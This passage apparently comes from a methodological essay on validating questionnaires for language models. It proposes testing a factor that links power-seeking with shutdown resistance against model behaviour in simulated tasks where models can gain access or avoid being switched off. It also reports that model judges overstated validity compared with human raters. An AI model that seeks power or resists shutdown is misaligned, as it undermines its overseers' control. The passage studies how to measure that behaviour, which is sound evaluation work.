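The factor therefore needs to be checked against outside criteria, like the school grades that Zhang and Wang used in their study of self-confidence. A factor that links power-seeking with resistance to shutdown would be compared with how the models behave in simulated tasks where they can acquire access or avoid being switched off. Humans should score at least a sample of those runs. In Contreras's study, the models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models but at only .18 with human ratings, so an evaluator who relied on model judges alone would have thought the questionnaire was valid.
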